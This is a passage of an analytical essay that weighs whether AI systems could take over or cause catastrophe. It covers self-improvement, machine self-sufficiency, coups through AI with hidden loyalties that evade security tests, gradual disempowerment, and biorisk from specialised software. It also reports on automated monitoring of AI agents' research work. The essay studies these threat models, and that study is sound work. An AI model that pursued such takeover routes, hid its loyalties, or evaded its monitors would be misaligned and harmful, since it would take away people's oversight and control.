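The bullseye essay, by a computational physicist, argues that these writers underestimate how hard it is to defeat humanity. One of Yudkowsky's scenarios has four or five very difficult steps, including inventing tiny factories built from proteins. Computational physics suggests why such a plan would be hard to carry out in secret. Solving the basic equation of quantum mechanics exactly for even a few atoms can require more computer memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and they often have to do an experiment to find out whether an approximation is good enough. An AI would probably have to do the same with its proteins. Experiments take time, some of them fail, and people might notice them.

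A system could also use experiments to correct its own flaws, but the part that does the correcting may itself be flawed. The physicist's example is an AI that is almost certain the Earth is flat. More evidence won't turn it into a good scientist, because it will explain each new fact with a more elaborate conspiracy. The physicist also expects other AI systems to hinder a rogue one. If a thousand equally powerful safe systems are looking for each rogue, making all of them more powerful doesn't help the rogue.

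Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that chess has misled people about what intelligence can do. A chess program sees the whole board and knows the rules, so better algorithms and more computing power make it stronger. He thinks knowledge matters at least as much in most important work. A physics student might reach the limits of what physicists know after reading twenty textbooks. Reading two hundred would not give her a superhuman understanding, because the rest would mostly repeat what she had already learned.

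New knowledge often has to come from trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a light-bulb filament. Lee expects that inventing a weapon would take an AI years of similar work, expensive machines and a lot of human help, and he doubts that people would help without understanding what they were doing and why. When Lee raised this problem in an interview, Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that don't depend on precise measurements, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them.

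Existing knowledge is also scattered. Lee borrows this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they needed was spread among millions of people. Knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help an AI design rockets. Lee therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips, and he doubts that armies would share what they know with a rogue AI. He accepts that AI systems may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but rejects the claim that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so quickly that it can take over the world.

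Lee gives good reasons to think that a very intelligent system would still lack much of what it needed to take control. But people sometimes help with projects they don't understand. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium for the atomic bomb, and most of them didn't know what the plant was for. Computers can also do some of the trial and error themselves. A reader who disagreed with Lee pointed out that chess programs can't search every line of play either, and rely on rules of thumb about which positions are good. Early programmers supplied these rules from human experience, but AlphaZero learned its own. Lee's objection is strongest where trials must take place in a laboratory, on a battlefield or in a market.

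Hayek's argument gives more reason to doubt that a central authority can govern well than to doubt that it can stay in control. The Soviet Union planned its economy centrally for about sixty years. It wasted a great deal, as Hayek would have expected, but the planners stayed in charge for most of that time. The system at the waterworks might also give the nurses and roofers foolish orders because it doesn't know their work, but this would weaken its control only if the townspeople could use its mistakes against it.

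### All of the abilities or any of them

Part of the disagreement comes from the structure of the arguments. Suppose there are five relevant abilities, and a future system has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the others. If it needs all five to take control, the chance is:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If any one of the five would be enough, the system fails only if it lacks all of them, and the chance is:

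1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Two people could therefore agree about every ability and still reach opposite conclusions. The physicist's multi-step plan has the "all" structure, since failure at any step ruins it, while Sotala's list has the "any" structure, because each crucial capability might be enough to do terrible damage. However, the physicist and Sotala are estimating different things, because Sotala's list covers catastrophe as well as control, and an ability that could kill millions of people might not let a system govern the survivors.

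An AI system's chances of gaining each ability are unlikely to be independent. In the discussion of the bullseye essay, someone made this point to the commenter who thought an agent would need all eight abilities. They argued that a person usually gets better in one or a few fields at a time, whereas GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything.

A simple model illustrates the effect of correlation between the five abilities. With probability c, a system gains either all five or none. Otherwise, it gains or fails to gain each ability independently. The correlation between any two abilities is then also c.

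| Correlation (c) | Chance of having all five | Chance of having at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Correlation between the abilities brings the two figures closer together. It makes a takeover that needs all five abilities much more plausible, but it also lowers the chance that a system has one dangerous ability and none of the others. Someone who replies to the physicist that abilities improve together has to accept both results.

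Developing one ability can also limit another. The physicist compares a champion triathlete with a relay team made up of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. The relay team wins because the triathlete has to divide training time among three sports. If developers face similar trade-offs, having one ability makes a system less likely to have another. In the extreme case, each system has exactly one of the five abilities, so the chance that a system has all five is zero.

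The commenter who doubted the eight abilities never accepted that GPT-4's progress settled the matter. The commenter replied that performance in different fields is correlated in people too, yet nobody is better than 99.9% of workers in all eight. The two agreed that one AI might surpass all humans in those fields. They still disagreed about whether it would also surpass all the other AIs, which the doubter thought it would need to do to gain control of the world. On this view, the main danger is one group of systems getting far ahead of the rest, rather than AI in general becoming very capable.

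The more systems developers build, the more likely it is that at least one has all five abilities. If they built twenty, each with an independent 3% chance of having all five, the chance that at least one did would be about 46%. But the others might help people stop it.

Under Carlsmith's conditions, a system needs both planning and strategic awareness, but any one of several abilities may be enough for the third condition, advanced capability. If there are five such abilities, and a system has an independent 50% chance of having each, it has about a 97% chance of having at least one. If planning and awareness also each have an independent 50% chance, the chance of meeting all three conditions is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 24%.

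Carlsmith's overall argument for catastrophe requires all six of its premises to be true. The first is that such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and the last two are that they will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes each probability conditional on the earlier premises being true, so he can multiply them without assuming independence. In 2021 he gave the first premise about 65% and the whole argument about 5%. Given the first premise, the other five together therefore had a probability of about 8%, equivalent to about 60% each. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.

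### Could skill at AI research supply the rest?

These calculations treat a system's abilities as fixed. If a system can add to its abilities, critics of the coverage argument have a strong reply. A system skilled only at AI research would fail almost any test of breadth, but if it could build whatever ability it lacked, its gaps would protect people only until it filled them. How long that took would depend on how quickly AI research can improve AI, and on which abilities it improves.

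Bostrom's model of this process is a simple equation:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system contributes to the effort, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially.

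Benthall objects that recalcitrance may grow too, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. The table illustrates this with a system whose intelligence is I and whose optimisation power is I + 1, where the 1 comes from human researchers. It compares a constant recalcitrance of 10 with one that also starts at 10 but rises as I + 9.

| Intelligence (I) | Growth with constant recalcitrance | Growth with rising recalcitrance |
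|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 99 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 999 | 100 | 0.99 |

If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, growth never exceeds 1, however intelligent the system becomes. Progress continues at a nearly steady pace and there is no explosion. If recalcitrance rose only with the square root of intelligence, growth would keep speeding up, though less than exponentially. Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, so nobody can check which case is closest to reality.

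Benthall then looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence and of superpowers such as hacking and social manipulation. A system can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. It cannot intelligently improve the assumptions it held before it saw any data. After that, it needs better hardware or more data, both of which have to come from outside the system. He concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to policy on access to data.

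Benthall argues that a system with fixed hardware and no new data could not improve forever. He doesn't show that it would reach its limits soon, and he calls his argument less than decisive. AI companies also buy new hardware every year and collect data from their users, so a system could improve quickly for as long as people kept supplying both.

### What the measurements suggest

Economists have begun to replace Bostrom's undefined quantities with measurable ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. This loop would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and computing power stay the same, only if a 1% improvement in algorithms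 raised the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential at a steady rate, as in Bostrom's model with constant recalcitrance. Below 1%, growth gradually fades.

To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return on research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

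They estimate the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, from data on how scores rise with computing power. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if the second is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra index point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

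There is little evidence for the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI was not clearly making engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

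Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the loop seems to be getting stronger. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure below 9%. The threshold is just as uncertain. In one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the same formula raises the return on research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough for self-sustaining progress. The calculation helps researchers decide what to measure, but it can't yet show whether AI companies have reached the threshold.

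Anthropic has published a more direct measure of how much AI research its own systems do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's R&D Automation Index uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement.

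In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

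Claude's share of the work is rising very fast, but that share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the total effect may well be larger. But the remaining supervision could limit the overall speed, as the slowest task does in the economists' models of other jobs.

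Cunningham and colleagues also present evidence about judgement, which people often say is the research skill that machines lack. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Earlier forecasts were cautious. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, and he works for a company that sells AI systems.

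### Which abilities would improve

Even a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement might not supply the missing abilities a system would need to take control. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to come first and to help mainly with work that a computer can check easily, such as programming, games and mathematics. Progress in messier fields might be slow during that time.

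The loop could also stall because AI speeds up only part of the research. Suppose a model's training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage needed no computing power at all, the other would need as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary burst a "growth spurt".

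Their distinction suggests that some missing abilities on Bostrom's list would be much easier to build than others. A system can practise hacking on copies of ordinary software, and a computer can check at once whether a break-in has worked. Persuasion is harder to practise because success depends on how real people react, though a system that talks to millions of customers would have plenty of chances to learn. Long-term strategy is harder still, because a plan to control a country may take years to succeed or fail and then provides only one example to learn from. The difficulty of practising technology research depends on the technology, since a program can test software in seconds but may have to wait weeks for a biology experiment.

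Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system working only on benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would make it much easier for the system to acquire abilities it lacks, and might also overcome the weakness of today's models at long-term learning. Nobody knows how likely a narrow system is to discover one. Critics who argue that AI research could fill every gap are relying on a discovery like this, at least for abilities that a system can't easily practise on a computer.

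The system would also need computing power for its experiments, and would depend on people to supply the buildings and electricity. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies can also monitor the work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, blocking about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. People therefore see very little of the work, and the protection depends mostly on other AI systems detecting problems.

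A system with goals of its own might have a reason not to improve itself. Bales and colleagues describe an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI may see self-improvement as a risk because it may be unable to control its improved successor's goals, the same problem its human makers face with it. The argument is less reassuring if people decide to build the successor. People at Anthropic already make that decision, and Claude does a growing share of the work.

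## Would it have to keep the economy running without people?

Even a system with every ability on Bostrom's list would need electricity and replacements for chips that wear out. Today people make the chips and keep the power stations working. A system that got rid of people would have to take over the mines, factories, power lines and repair work, which together draw on nearly every practical domain. The coverage argument is strongest in this case, because no people would be left to do what the system couldn't.

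### Self-sufficiency

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a test for this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She asks when a population of AI systems could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. To stay running, the systems would have to repair the power grid and their data centres. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need to replace materials that ran out and guard against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

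The systems would need enough robots as well as the knowledge to do all this. If people had never given them enough, the grid might fail before the machines could build the robots to repair it. Cotra chose the test because of its link to human extinction, since machines that killed the last person before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

An AI system that ran the economy without people would still not need all human knowledge, because there would be no patients, pupils or diners to serve. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that an automated economy could grow just as fast whether or not AI could replace doctors, lawyers and babysitters. He estimates that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Step 2 of the argument, that human roles draw on all domains, therefore overstates what the machines would have to cover,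 though what remains is still very large.

### Replacing one chip

AI chips fail often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, during which faulty chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. The table shows roughly how the industries involved would replace a failed chip.

| Step | Do machines do it alone today? | What people do |
|---|---|---|
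| Notice the fault and move the work to other chips | Usually | Investigate unusual faults |
| Mine quartz | No | Blast rock, run the site and repair equipment |
| Refine it into silicon and slice it into wafers | Partly | Load and maintain furnaces and saws |
| Print circuits on the wafers | Mostly, while nothing breaks | Set up, adjust and repair the machines |
| Join the chip to its memory and test it | Partly | Set up production lines and trace defects |
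| Ship it to the data centre | No | Drive, fly, load and unload |
| Swap it for the failed chip | Rarely | Open the server and change the part |
| Supply electricity | Mostly, for short periods | Maintain plants, mend lines and deliver fuel |

Software handles the first step well, and a modern chip factory can run for long stretches with few people touching the wafers. Nearly everywhere else, machines do much of the work, but people set them up and repair them. Each step also has its own suppliers. A mine needs tyres for its trucks, and the most advanced machines for printing circuits have about 100,000 parts.

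Even the seemingly easy last steps could stay manual for some time after AI can do office work. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that the job of physically stacking chips in an AI company's data centre would not necessarily be automated soon after the jobs people do on laptops.

Nobody seems to have mapped the whole chain in detail. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra and Lee, the journalist who doubted that a single AI system could take over the world, discuss how many people the chain involves. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to track the number as it shrinks.

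Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies could make money by training AI on this tacit knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Her answer is more convincing if the AI learns while the engineers are still there, because once they were gone, it would have to experiment on a factory that might already be failing.

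An AI system would have some time to learn how. If each of Meta's 220 interruptions had meant a dead chip, which overstates the losses, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year. With no replacements, about half would still work after seven years (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52). The electricity would probably fail much sooner, perhaps within days on a grid with no staff. A system that had secured its own power supply would therefore need to learn to repair power lines right away but could learn to make chips later.

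### Are there enough robots?

Robots would have to do most of this physical work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work. Factories bought around 570,000 robotic arms, which are useful but generally stay in one place.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly improve enough at the end of 2027 that demand for them soars. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

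By a rough calculation, the number of robots alone might not be an obstacle for long. Twenty million people working 40 hours each supply 800 million hours of labour a week. About 4.8 million robots could supply as much if they were as good as people and worked all 168 hours of the week. That is roughly one year's output at the lower end of the plausible range.

Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands, which have a dense sense of touch and great precision, or human bodies, which heal and can work for decades. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. But if an elbow motor wears out after one week, as in Lee's example, the robot has saved only about $5,000 and somebody has to repair it. Cotra thinks robots' control software holds them back more than their bodies do. Binder agrees,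 noting that people have long done skilled work through remote-controlled machines, and that amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks.

The missing tasks are also spread across the world. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person carrying parts to the machine or fixing it. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Gaps like this in a thousand places can't easily be combined into a few full-time jobs the way the towns combined their bookkeepers' work.

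### When might machines become self-sufficient?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones on the path. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce some output without people, however slowly. No major industry has reached this point. Without farmers, for example, tractors would stand idle. An industry reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output.

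Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay mostly about software engineering (SWE), gives Cotra's median date for parity in AI production as mid-2032. The essay's own median is late 2034, for a harder version that includes winning wars. Parity implies adequacy, so Cotra's date suggests an even chance of adequacy within about six years. In the debate with Lee, she gave self-sufficiency an even chance within ten. Adequacy and self-sufficiency differ slightly, since a factory might keep running for a while without being able to last, but the gap between the two estimates still suggests that these dates are rough guesses.

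Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar ask how fast machines could multiply once they can do the work, a process they call an "industrial explosion" in their 2025 essay of that name. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robot factories build more robot factories, at first doubling about once a year. In the last stage, which they call very speculative, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss natural resources as a limit on this growth and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

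Binder calculates a similar figure for robot factories using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines replaced all labour and the economy reinvested nearly everything, physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. The first doubling from today's economy would take several years because so few autonomous robots exist. The calculation assumes that AI can already do any work people do, so it does not predict when that will happen.

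Binder also considers an economy in which people must still do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer to the argument that weak links would prevent rapid growth. But even that larger economy would stop if the people disappeared, so machines could come to do nearly all the world's work long before they could keep running without people.

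### People working under a machine's orders

An AI system seeking control would not need to wait until it was self-sufficient if people would work for it. Cotra imagines unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI with the expertise they lack tells them what to do with their hands. Lee accepts that this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse.

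Some workers would not have to know who was giving the orders. A system with money could hire them through ordinary companies, and they could work without knowing the purpose, as the staff at Oak Ridge did when they enriched uranium. Force can also work. The political scientist Peter Liberman concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers, including Nazi Germany in Western Europe, had extracted a great deal from modern industrial societies. French workers and managers knew how to run their factories, so the Germans didn't need to know how to run every one.

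Workers in such a position can still do damage. In 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, using information from its former chief engineer. As machines take over more jobs, fewer people would have this kind of access, and a system could watch or bribe a few thousand more easily than tens of millions. Cotra therefore thinks it matters a great deal whether the system needs a million people or a thousand. However, if the last thousand have skills that nobody can replace, a strike by a handful of them could stop everything. Unskilled workers following instructions through an earpiece would have much less bargaining power.

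### Soldiers and officials

Somebody has to apply force, so soldiers, police and officials matter far out of proportion to their numbers. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, equal to less than 1% of the country's workers. Replacing all of them with AI would barely change the share of the economy's work that AI does, but it would remove people who can refuse an order to attack their fellow citizens.

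Such refusals have decided who governs. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry. But members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need for cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The people who build military AI could give it a hidden loyalty to themselves that would go undetected in security tests and take effect after the armed forces deployed the system. A small group could also keep the best systems for its own use and gain an advantage in hacking, weapons design and strategy. In each case people seize power with the help of AI, but an AI system with its own goals might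 use the same opportunities.

These machines would need to fight, watch people and run a bureaucracy, but could leave medicine and plumbing to the population. They might also be easier to build in large numbers than the robots a self-sufficient economy needs. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16 million drones in 2025, a thousand times the number of humanoids. They think the same jump in demand could raise output to between 100 and 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030.

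Many of today's drones are little more than toys or flying cameras, and no drone can search a house or guard a prison as a person can. Armed robots also need technicians, who might refuse to work. But a coup may be over in days, before much of the equipment breaks down. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments and AI companies require AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts inspect those systems for hidden loyalties. If those measures worked, an AI soldier could refuse an illegal order, as the KGB officers did.

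### Handing over power gradually

People might also lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income and spend much of it, so firms make what workers want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and willing citizens, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

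Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better at many of these roles. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and income moves from workers to the owners of machines. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters, while the companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each change makes the others harder to resist. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but steadily lose influence. In the worst outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

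At the waterworks, the town might first let a program handle purchasing, and later let it set prices and control the valves. The council would still approve the program's reports, though nobody there could check them. At first the town could go back to the old system, but twenty years later, everyone who knew how to run the plant by hand might have retired. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that delegation alone isn't permanent loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the machines.

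Thousands of specialised systems could take over these roles, but together they would need broad coverage. Kulveit and colleagues agree with the coverage argument on this point, but they disagree about the transition, during which they think people could lose most of their influence while machines still depended on some people.

It is uncertain how much political power depends on economic usefulness. Binder compares a fully automated country with a state that is funded by oil and can therefore ignore its citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Retired people also have a lot of influence in many democracies. Laws and voting rights can therefore protect people whom the economy doesn't need. However, these protections have only existed in states with human soldiers and officials, so they offer limited evidence about a state that has neither.

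### Systems that do not plan to survive

Dependence on people deters a system only if it wants to keep running and understands what it needs, and a malfunctioning system may do neither. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) includes among the possible causes of a loss of control "pure malfunctions", in which the system is not pursuing a goal that conflicts with its makers' wishes. Stix and colleagues expect that such failures might still happen occasionally even if researchers learned to give AI the right goals, because they are hard to rule out in advance.

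A person could also use a system to attack others without caring whether the system survived. It would need to be able to do the damage, but it wouldn't need to know how to mine quartz or repair a power line afterwards. Even a system with the goal of surviving might misjudge how much it depended on people, just as MYCIN failed to account for the danger of fluid loss in cholera.

A system that couldn't sustain itself would be limited in what it could do next. If it wrecked the power grid, it could lose its own electricity and be unable to continue the attack. Killing everyone would also be much harder than killing many people, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, populations are spread out and survivors may adapt. But some kinds of harm don't need the system to keep running. An infectious disease, for example, could keep spreading after the computers that helped design it lost power.

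## Can a specialised system cause a catastrophe?

A system that doesn't have to govern anyone, or even survive its own attack, could do harm with very few abilities. It is less clear whether a few abilities are enough to kill ten million people, the minimum for a catastrophe under Sotala's definition. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that losing control to AI would require general intelligence, but argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous field is enough for disaster, just as a toddler with a gun can kill. But the toddler depends on someone leaving a gun within reach, and much of the dispute is about what a specialised system would need from the people and machines around it.

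### Savants and the tools they act through

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that specialised software is a nearer danger than superintelligence. He defines a "savant" as any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. A pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold are both savants by this definition.

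Sotos then separates the "central system", which decides what to do, from the "peripheral systems" through which it changes the world. Peripheral systems include weapons, laboratories, power grids and even language, because words can move people to act. A central system without any peripheral systems is harmless however intelligent it is, like a patient who is awake but completely paralysed. A peripheral system can kill without a central system, as asteroids and smallpox have done. Stalin's security services killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938, and Sotos points out that Stalin could not have done this from Switzerland, even with the same intelligence.

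Sotos mainly argues that a person with a savant can do what a superintelligence might do later. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into producing it. Sotos thinks malicious people will do this sooner, using specialised software to design the plague and their own staff and equipment to produce it. The person supplies whatever the savant lacks, including the planning and strategic awareness on Carlsmith's list of conditions. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, worked this way. The worm was very good at one kind of sabotage, and its makers, widely believed to be American and Israeli agencies, chose the target and understood the politics.

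In these cases, as with MYCIN, the system's gaps don't limit the harm. A defender of the coverage argument can still fairly say that the machine is only a tool that somebody uses, as step 4 predicts for a system with gaps.

Sotos is less convincing when he says that a biology savant must exist before any superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology. A general system might learn biology along with everything else, without anyone building a specialised one first.

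Sotos also argues that defenders need broader knowledge than an attacker, because an attacker can choose one disease while defenders have to be ready for all of them. If he is right, the burden of covering every domain falls mainly on the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. He may overstate the imbalance, because some defences, such as masks and clean indoor air, work against many airborne diseases even if nobody knows in advance which one will come.

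### How many people could end civilisation?

To compare the two dangers, Sotos uses a simple model. Suppose N people each know how to end civilisation, by which he means a profound loss of technology or human extinction, and each has the same probability P of doing it in any given year. If they act independently, civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(N × y). Setting that to one half gives the median survival time in years:

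median survival = ln(0.5) ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one occurs is 231 years. Adding one more person shortens it by 28 days. Sotos infers that the arrival of the first superintelligence might matter no more than the training of the 3,001st molecular biologist.

That inference assumes that a superintelligence is no more likely than a biologist to end civilisation, so Sotos also considers a far more hostile one. In a 2008 survey, researchers who study such risks estimated a 5% chance that a superintelligent machine would kill a billion people before 2100. Sotos raises this to 5% every year, which is equivalent to the risk from 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a given year. He argues that 50,000 people with the power to end civilisation are a more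 immediate and probable prospect than software with the goal of killing everyone.

Putting the 50,000 back into his formula lowers the median from 231 years to about 13. The table shows how much the result depends on the number of dangerous people already in the world.

| People able to end civilisation (N) | Median survival | Loss from one more such person | Median survival with the hostile superintelligence |
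|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 8.7 years |
| 180,000 | 3.85 years | 11 minutes | 3.0 years |

In the first row, the machine accounts for about 94% of the yearly risk once it exists, and removing all 3,000 people would add less than a year to the median. Even the survey's original figure, spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, is equivalent to about 560 people and would cut the median from 231 years to 195. Superintelligence is unimportant in this model only if N is very large or the machine is barely more hostile than a biologist.

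Sotos thinks N, the number of people able to end civilisation, may be very large. His figure of 180,000 is the number of people who wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, civilisation would have had about a 14% chance of surviving from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. With 3,000 people, the chance would have been 97%. Survival is therefore evidence against the larger figure, but it is weak evidence because nobody would be around to record the other outcome. Sotos concedes that knowledge may not be enough without money. He counts 2,755 people and families with a billion dollars, which at the same odds gives civilisation a median survival time of about 250 years.

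Having the skill is also different from wanting to use it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, observes that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have the expertise or resources for a biological attack. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who fears that AI will give the skill to people who already have the motive. If he is right, simply counting the people with the skill understates the danger, since those whom AI adds to N might have a much higher P than the scientists already in it. Sotos's method can allow for this by counting a person with three times the usual P as three people, but only if that person's P is known.

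The assumption of independence causes another difficulty. Sotos argues that nobody can rule out a microbe capable of ending civilisation, but that doesn't show that one is possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no such microbe can exist, so that P is zero for everybody, and a 50% chance that P is two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but with 3,000 people the chance of surviving 231 years rises from 50% to 62.5%. The chance of survival never drops below 50% over any period, so there is no median survival time. Events can also change P for everyone at once. A published design could raise it for thousands of people on the same day, and better controls on laboratory supplies could lower it.

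### A machine that designs medicines

Sotos's savants need a malicious person to cause a catastrophe. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a specialised system that could be deadly without one. He credited part of the idea to Toby Ord.

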